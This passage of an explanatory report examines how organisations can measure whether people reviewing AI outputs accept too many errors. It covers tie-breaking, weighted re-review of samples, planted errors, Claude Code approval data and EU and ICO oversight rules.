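The pooled results show where the gain comes from. In 1,000 cases, the AI is right and the first person wrong in about 210, and the first person is right and the AI wrong in about 130. Both are right in about 560 and both wrong in about 100. As described earlier, advised users adopt 34% of the correct advice that contradicts them and reject 80% of the incorrect advice; an independent second person sides with the AI in 71% of the cases where it is right and against it in 47% of the cases where it is wrong.

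| | Advised user | Tie-breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers where both agree | 560 | 560 |
| Right answers where only the AI was right | 71 of 210 | 149 of 210 |
| Right answers where only the first person was right | 104 of 130 | 61 of 130 |
| Total right answers | 735 (73.5%) | 770 (77%) |
| Share of the AI's correct answers accepted | 82% | 92% |
| Share of the AI's errors accepted | 55% | 73% |

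In this example, tie-breaking is 3.5 percentage points more accurate than an advised user. Berger and colleagues' estimate, from a statistical model of the individual cases, is slightly higher. But tie-breaking accepts nearly three-quarters of the AI's errors. Compared with an advised user, it gets 78 more cases right when the AI is right and 43 fewer when the AI is wrong. Tie-breaking is therefore the better choice only if accepting an AI error is less than about 1.8 times as bad as overruling a correct answer.

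Berger and colleagues conclude that tie-breaking performs better because advised users can't discriminate well enough between good and bad advice and don't use advice enough. In these pooled figures, nearly all of the advantage comes from correcting the second problem, people's reluctance to give up their own answers. The overall acceptance rates in the table give a d′ of about 0.79 for both procedures, while c falls from −0.52 to −1.02 with tie-breaking.

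The procedure takes considerable staff time. A second person has to decide 20% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset (the main results give 22% as the lower figure, but the rate for expert endoscopists was 20%). In the example, 340 second decisions produce 35 more right answers, or about one for every ten. The first person also loses any time that the AI would have saved them. The AI alone would also have been right in 770 cases, so on average the procedure only matches its accuracy. The results vary between datasets, and some organisations need a human decision for legal reasons, but a hospital considering the procedure should first compare it with the AI alone using its own figures.

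The procedure would do better if people and AI systems made unrelated mistakes. If each person is right with probability *q* and the AI with probability *p*, and their errors are independent, the final answer is right with probability

*qp* + *q*²(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)*p*.

The first term covers the cases where the first person and the AI are both right. The other two cover the cases where only one of them is right and the second person agrees with that one. With *q* = 69% and *p* = 77%, as in the example, this gives 80.6%. The actual figure is lower, at 77%, because people tend to get the same cases wrong as the AI.

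The results depend heavily on the second person's skill. In the five datasets that allowed this comparison, a strong second person raised accuracy six to 17 points above that of an advised user, depending on how good the first person was, while a weak one lowered it by one to three points. Junior staff can therefore decide first, but senior staff should settle the disagreements, which are a minority of cases. The procedure helps little if nobody is good at the task. With hotel reviews, where people alone were right only 51% of the time, some groups who saw the AI's answer along with an explanation or the AI's accuracy did better than tie-breaking.

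Nobody in these datasets was breaking a tie. At work, the second person would probably know that a colleague and the AI had disagreed, and might take more care or try to guess which answer was the AI's. The procedure also needs answers that a computer can compare, such as "benign" or "malignant". Two people and an AI will never write the same discharge letter, so for drafts the procedure would have to apply to particular questions, such as whether the stated dose is correct.

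### Choosing a remedy for the fault

The choice of procedure should start from users' measured acceptance rates. Comparing users' c with the best cut-off, given the tool's accuracy and the harm from each kind of mistake, shows whether they accept too much or too little.

| Fault | Remedy to try first | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Users accept too much | Hide the AI's answer behind a button, or ask about its assumptions before users can accept it | Users reject more correct outputs |
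| Users accept too little from an AI that is better than they are | Tie-breaking, or abstention if the users are confident experts | More of the AI's errors get through |
| The same users swing between the two | Explanations that depend on their current trust | The tool misjudges their trust |
| Users can't tell correct outputs from incorrect ones, but experts can | Evidence that makes checking quick, and training on the tool's known weaknesses | Users overlook errors that the evidence or training doesn't cover |
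| Even experts can't tell | Abstention on doubtful cases | People do no better alone on those cases |

Low discrimination is the hardest of these faults to fix by changing the procedure. Forcing devices may help a little, as the meal experiment suggests, but thinking longer doesn't give people information they lack.

Combining several remedies is risky, since Ghosh and colleagues found that two sets of questions may be worse than one. Some remedies also work against each other. Asking users to answer first makes them more attached to their own answers, so it is a poor choice for experts who already ignore good advice, though it may suit a team that approves every output.

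## Monitoring acceptance in a tool already in use

Once a tool is in use, nobody has labelled its outputs as correct or incorrect in advance. An organisation can estimate the two acceptance rates by re-reviewing a sample of outputs, planting known errors, or waiting for results that show which outputs were correct.

### Re-reviewing a sample

Suppose a hospital's AI tool drafts 10,000 discharge summaries in three months. Doctors accept 9,200 and reject 800. The hospital can re-review only 600, so it picks 400 accepted summaries and 200 rejected ones at random. Experts check them against the patients' records without seeing what the doctors decided.

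| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| All summaries | 9,200 | 800 |
| Re-reviewed | 400 | 200 |
| Found correct | 380 | 120 |
| Found incorrect | 20 | 80 |
| Weight of each re-reviewed summary | 23 | 4 |
| Estimated correct | 8,740 | 480 |
| Estimated incorrect | 460 | 320 |

Each re-reviewed summary has to count for all the summaries it represents, which is 9,200/400 = 23 for an accepted one and 800/200 = 4 for a rejected one. The two rates are then

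correct-acceptance rate = 8,740 / (8,740 + 480) = 94.8%

false-acceptance rate = 460 / (460 + 320) = 59%.

Without the weights, the hospital would report a false-acceptance rate of 20%, because doctors accepted 20 of the 100 errors in the sample.

The method works with any sampling plan in which every output has a known, nonzero chance of selection. An output selected with probability π gets a weight of 1/π. The hospital could therefore re-review more of the summaries that are likely to contain errors, such as very long ones, and give each of them a smaller weight.

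The 95% interval for the false-acceptance rate is about 48% to 69%, and would be wider if some doctors accept far more errors than others. Most of the uncertainty comes from having found only 20 accepted errors, so any extra money should go towards re-reviewing more accepted summaries.

Many organisations instead review only rejections, because a rejection already looks like a problem. If this hospital re-reviewed only the 800 rejected summaries, it would find that about 480 were correct. It would probably conclude that its doctors were too suspicious and tell them to accept more, although they had already accepted more than half of the tool's errors. If the doctors then stopped reading and accepted everything, no rejections would be left to review, and the problem would seem solved.

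Re-review can still underestimate the false-acceptance rate if the experts miss the same errors as the doctors. If they missed half of the errors that doctors had accepted but recognised all of those that doctors had rejected, the estimated rate would fall from 59% to 42%. The experts should work from the original records, and a second expert should repeat some of their reviews.

### Planting errors in live work

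Airports have long tested security officers with threat image projection, a system that adds pictures of guns, knives or bombs to X-ray images of passengers' bags, usually 1% to 4% of them, and records whether the officer notices. An officer who flags a planted threat is told at once that it was fake, then checks the bag again without it. Like people who certify AI outputs, these officers have to pass nearly everything and catch rare exceptions.

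Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 officers at a European airport over four years. It took about 100 images per officer to reach a reliability of 0.7, which means that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between officers. The researchers found that reliability grew as a standard formula predicts. If a test has reliability *r*, a test *k* times as long has reliability

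*kr* / [1 + (*k* − 1)*r*].

By this formula, a reliability of 0.8 requires about 170 images and 0.9 about 390. Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8 if a low score has consequences for the officer. Few workplaces could collect that much data on one person. A doctor who signs 30 summaries a day, 2% of them with planted errors, would take 167 working days to see even 100 of those errors. Most organisations will have to measure a rate for the whole team instead.

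The officers' scores also predicted how well they did in nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. This is good evidence that performance on planted errors can reflect performance on real ones, even though officers in an earlier study thought about a third of the planted images looked unrealistic. But the airport's system recorded only hits and misses, so an officer who flagged every bag would have had a perfect score. An organisation that plants errors also needs a correct-acceptance rate, which it can get from re-review or by planting outputs it knows to be correct.

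Planting errors also changes the behaviour it is meant to measure. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), 102 students searched for a letter T that was present in only 10% of displays. When the researchers added displays with a T and told students afterwards where it was, the students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays, with hardly any more false alarms. In a further experiment with two target letters, the benefit for each letter depended on how often the researchers had planted it. If people who review text respond in the same way, a hospital that plants only wrong doses may make its doctors better at catching wrong doses but no better at catching omitted allergies. The doctors' false-acceptance rate would then be lower for planted errors than for real ones.

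*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports the largest published test of this kind with an AI tool. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask users to approve commands before it runs them. For the study, a research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers and replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 143 times, a false-acceptance rate of 86%. They refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

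The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic also published the result to justify replacing most approval requests with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that people review badly. The study doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers refused. Still, the 86% figure would be reassuring only if real users were far more motivated than the testers.

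### Waiting for outcomes

Later events sometimes show whether an output was correct, such as when a patient returns with a complication, a customer disputes a bill or a program crashes. These outcomes are often better ground truth than an expert's opinion, but they usually exist only for outputs that users accepted. If an AI recommends a loan and the bank officer refuses it, nobody finds out whether the applicant would have repaid. Outcomes alone can therefore show what share of accepted outputs were correct, but not the acceptance rates for correct and incorrect outputs.

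Many errors also never come to light. Suppose the hospital uses complaints to count the errors its doctors accepted, but only a third of those errors lead to one. It would count about 153 instead of 460, and would estimate the false-acceptance rate at 32% instead of 59%, even if it counted the rejected errors correctly. Outcomes may also arrive after the vendor has replaced the model that produced the output. Outcomes are most useful for finding serious errors that re-reviewers missed.

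### What edits and review times can show

Logs of edits, clicks and review times take almost no effort to collect, but they measure activity, not whether users spot errors. The most informative of these records is a very short review time. A doctor who accepts a three-page letter in four seconds hasn't checked it, because nobody can read that fast. A long review time is much weaker evidence that the doctor did check, since the doctor may have been on the phone. Edits are also weak evidence of checking, because a lawyer can correct six commas in a contract and leave the wrong termination date.

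*The AI Fluency Index* (Anthropic, 2026) analysed 9,830 conversations with Claude from one week in January 2026. When Claude produced something like a document or code, users gave more detailed instructions but were less likely to check facts (by 3.7 percentage points) or to ask Claude to explain its reasoning (by 3.1 points). They may have trusted the output because it looked finished. But Anthropic points out that they may also have checked it outside the conversation, for example by running the code or showing the document to a colleague.

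Users can also replace one kind of oversight with another. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users of Claude Code let it run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users with about 750 sessions. Yet the experienced users interrupted it more often, in 9% of turns instead of 5%. A manager who looked only at approvals would think that people became careless with experience, while one who looked only at interruptions would think they became more careful.

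Anthropic interprets the pattern as a change from approving each step to actively monitoring the work. That is plausible, but the data don't show whether users interrupted at the right moments. Only 32% of interruptions were to supply missing technical context or corrections, and 17% were because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. People who reach 750 sessions may also have started out different from those who gave up after ten.

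### When the tool gets better

As a tool improves, re-reviewing the same number of accepted outputs gives a less reliable estimate of how often users accept errors. Suppose the hospital's tool becomes 99.5% accurate, so that only 50 of 10,000 summaries are wrong, and doctors accept 9,700 summaries, including 30 of the wrong ones. A random sample of 400 accepted summaries would contain about one error on average. It would have a 29% chance of containing none, and the hospital would then estimate the false-acceptance rate at zero when it is really 60%. To find 20 accepted errors, as before, the hospital would have to re-review about 6,500 accepted summaries. It can combine several months of data or concentrate on risky cases, but at some point planting errors becomes the only practical way to get a useful estimate.

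The errors that remain after a tool is updated may be harder to spot. Suppose a tool makes 100 errors a month, 60 obvious and 40 subtle. Users accept 20% of the obvious errors and 80% of the subtle ones, or 12 + 32 = 44 errors. An update then removes 50 of the obvious errors. Users now accept 2 + 32 = 34 of the remaining 50, so the false-acceptance rate (the share of errors that users accept) rises from 44% to 68%, although users are as careful as before and fewer errors get through. Organisations should therefore report the number of accepted errors per 1,000 outputs as well as the false-acceptance rate.

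The prevalence effect described earlier may also make users less vigilant. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, a research review, people miss rare targets mainly because they become less willing to report a target. A similar shift among users certifying AI outputs would lead them to accept more outputs, both correct and incorrect.

Some of that change may be justified. If a user's d′ is 1 and accepting an error is nine times as bad as rejecting a correct output, then by the formula for the best cut-off given earlier, the user should accept 17% of the errors from a tool that is right 85% of the time, but 97% from a tool that is right 99% of the time. With the better tool, the best cut-off reduces the total loss by less than 1% compared with accepting everything. To do better, the user needs a way to raise d′, such as a quick look at the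 source document.

An acceptance log doesn't show whether users are showing this kind of sensible deference or not paying attention. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's requests to run a command or take a similar action. If 1% of those requests were dangerous, users who refuse 3% could be catching all the dangerous ones or none. Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so the same people don't approve everything. But plans involve more matters of taste than single commands do, and people may reject a plan only because they want something different.

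The best way to separate the two explanations is to plant some errors that a ten-second check would expose and others that only a long investigation would find. Users who catch only the easy errors are probably using their time well, while those who miss both kinds aren't checking.

### Updates and changing habits

Acceptance rates measured with one version of a model may not hold for the next. An update can fix common errors and introduce new ones that users haven't learned to look for. The log should record which version produced each output, and the organisation should test the new version on stored cases with known answers before releasing it. If the organisation gives the update to half of its users first, it can also compare the two groups over the same weeks.

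Users may take a while to adjust their trust when a tool changes. In Anthropic's data, the longest stretches in which Claude Code worked without stopping (the top 0.1% of turns) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. The growth was smooth across model releases. Anthropic suggests several possible causes, including that regular users gradually came to trust the tool and gave it more ambitious work. If trust does change gradually, acceptance in the first week after an update partly reflects experience with the old model. The longest stretches became somewhat shorter from mid-January, while the number of users doubled by mid-February. An organisation should therefore follow the same people over time, since an influx of new users can look like a change in trust.

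Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have at some point turned off approval requests or told the tool not to ask again about shell commands. Outputs that go through without review still count as accepted, and an evaluator who leaves them out will overestimate how much users check.

Feeding users' decisions back into the tool can make matters worse. If the hospital treated every accepted summary as a correct example when testing or training the next version, those examples would include about 460 errors.

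### What regulators and companies ask for

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee "high-risk" AI systems, which include some used in employment, education and law enforcement. The provider must supply the system in a way that lets overseers understand its limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it and remain aware of automation bias. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border uses.

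These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, took effect six days earlier, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products.

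Article 14 sets no maximum false-acceptance rate and doesn't require anyone to measure one. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that such a requirement is hard to check with traditional compliance tests. In *Automation bias in the AI Act* (2025), Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the law puts too much responsibility on providers and neglects the design and working conditions that cause automation bias. They also discuss how hard it is to enforce a duty of awareness. A company could prove that its staff had attended a course on automation bias, but the physicians with AI training described earlier still did worse when given faulty advice.

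Britain's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), comes closer to asking for measurement. Its audit guidance, *Human review*, tells organisations to log every override with the reason, document how they sample decisions and how many they sample, and set acceptable error rates. It also suggests "mystery shopping" exercises that use deliberately misleading information. Like re-reviewing only rejections, an override log alone would miss the outputs that users accepted, so the sampling matters more.

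The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* also describes a manager who uses a tool that scores job applicants. The manager has been trained to review every candidate but concentrates on those the tool marks green, and only glances at those it marks red before rejecting them. An average acceptance rate over all candidates would hide this difference, so the rate should be calculated separately for each kind of verdict. Here the missed errors would mostly be good candidates who never got an interview.

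Microsoft's guidance is older but closer to the approach described here. In *Appropriate reliance on GenAI* (2024), Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu reviewed about 50 papers. They start from the case-by-case ideal but acknowledge that outputs may be partly right and that ground truth is often unavailable. They also warn that remedies such as explanations can increase overreliance, so product teams should test each remedy with their own users. They suggest testing for complementarity. This test is easier to explain to a manager, but it still requires ground truth and doesn't show whether people are accepting incorrect outputs or rejecting correct ones.

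*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Scale AI, which supplies data and evaluations for AI, tested 16 AI systems on 750 questions about patients' medical records and calculated how many answers a human would have to review for the whole process to be 76% reliable. GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate alone (72.8% and 72.5%), but GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of its answers and Sonnet 5 only 29.6%. A buyer who compared only accuracy would have missed this difference. The calculation relies on an assumption about how well people review the answers they receive, which a buyer should replace with measured acceptance rates.

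### Whether a signature gives false assurance

A human signature may make people trust an AI system more without making its outputs any better. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* illustrates this with two imaginary hospitals that use the same AI to plan treatments. One applies the plans automatically, and the other has doctors review them. Many people would prefer the second, but if the AI is right 90% of the time and the doctors 80%, it isn't obvious that the doctors can tell which plans to change. The article argues that there is strong evidence that human involvement makes people more willing to adopt AI, but much weaker evidence that it reduces the risks.

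About 92% of the discharge summaries the tool drafts are correct, compared with about 95% of those that doctors accept. A patient who hears that a doctor checked the summary would probably expect a bigger improvement than three percentage points.

One reply is that oversight has other purposes, such as having a doctor explain a decision, take responsibility for it or listen to a patient who disputes it. The In-Mind article accepts this only if the doctor can actually explain or change the decision. It recommends that organisations first decide what the human is there to do, then provide the training, authority and working conditions to do it, and keep other safeguards in place. This answers the objection for contested decisions, but a signature still isn't evidence that a decision is accurate.

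Another reply is to stop claiming human review where there is none. The ICO says employers can either make sure that a person meaningfully considers every candidate or treat the decisions as automated and apply the legal safeguards for automated decisions. The same choice seems right for certification in general, and it fits the earlier case of the clerk whose approval of billing codes was worth less than an audit. An organisation that wants the signature to remain a sign of quality should publish how many errors the signers catch.

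### What a credible claim must report

An organisation that claims its users' trust in an AI tool is well calibrated should report:

- the task, the users, the dates and the version of the tool
- who decided which outputs were correct, and whether they could see the AI's answer or the user's verdict
- both acceptance rates, with the number of correct and incorrect outputs behind each, the weights used and the margin of error
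- separate rates for real and planted errors, and for each important kind of output
- the tool's accuracy, the number of accepted errors per 1,000 outputs and the share of outputs that nobody reviewed
- how much worse one mistake is than the other, and whether users' review did better than accepting everything or rejecting everything
- the time that review takes, and any change to the tool or its users since the measurement
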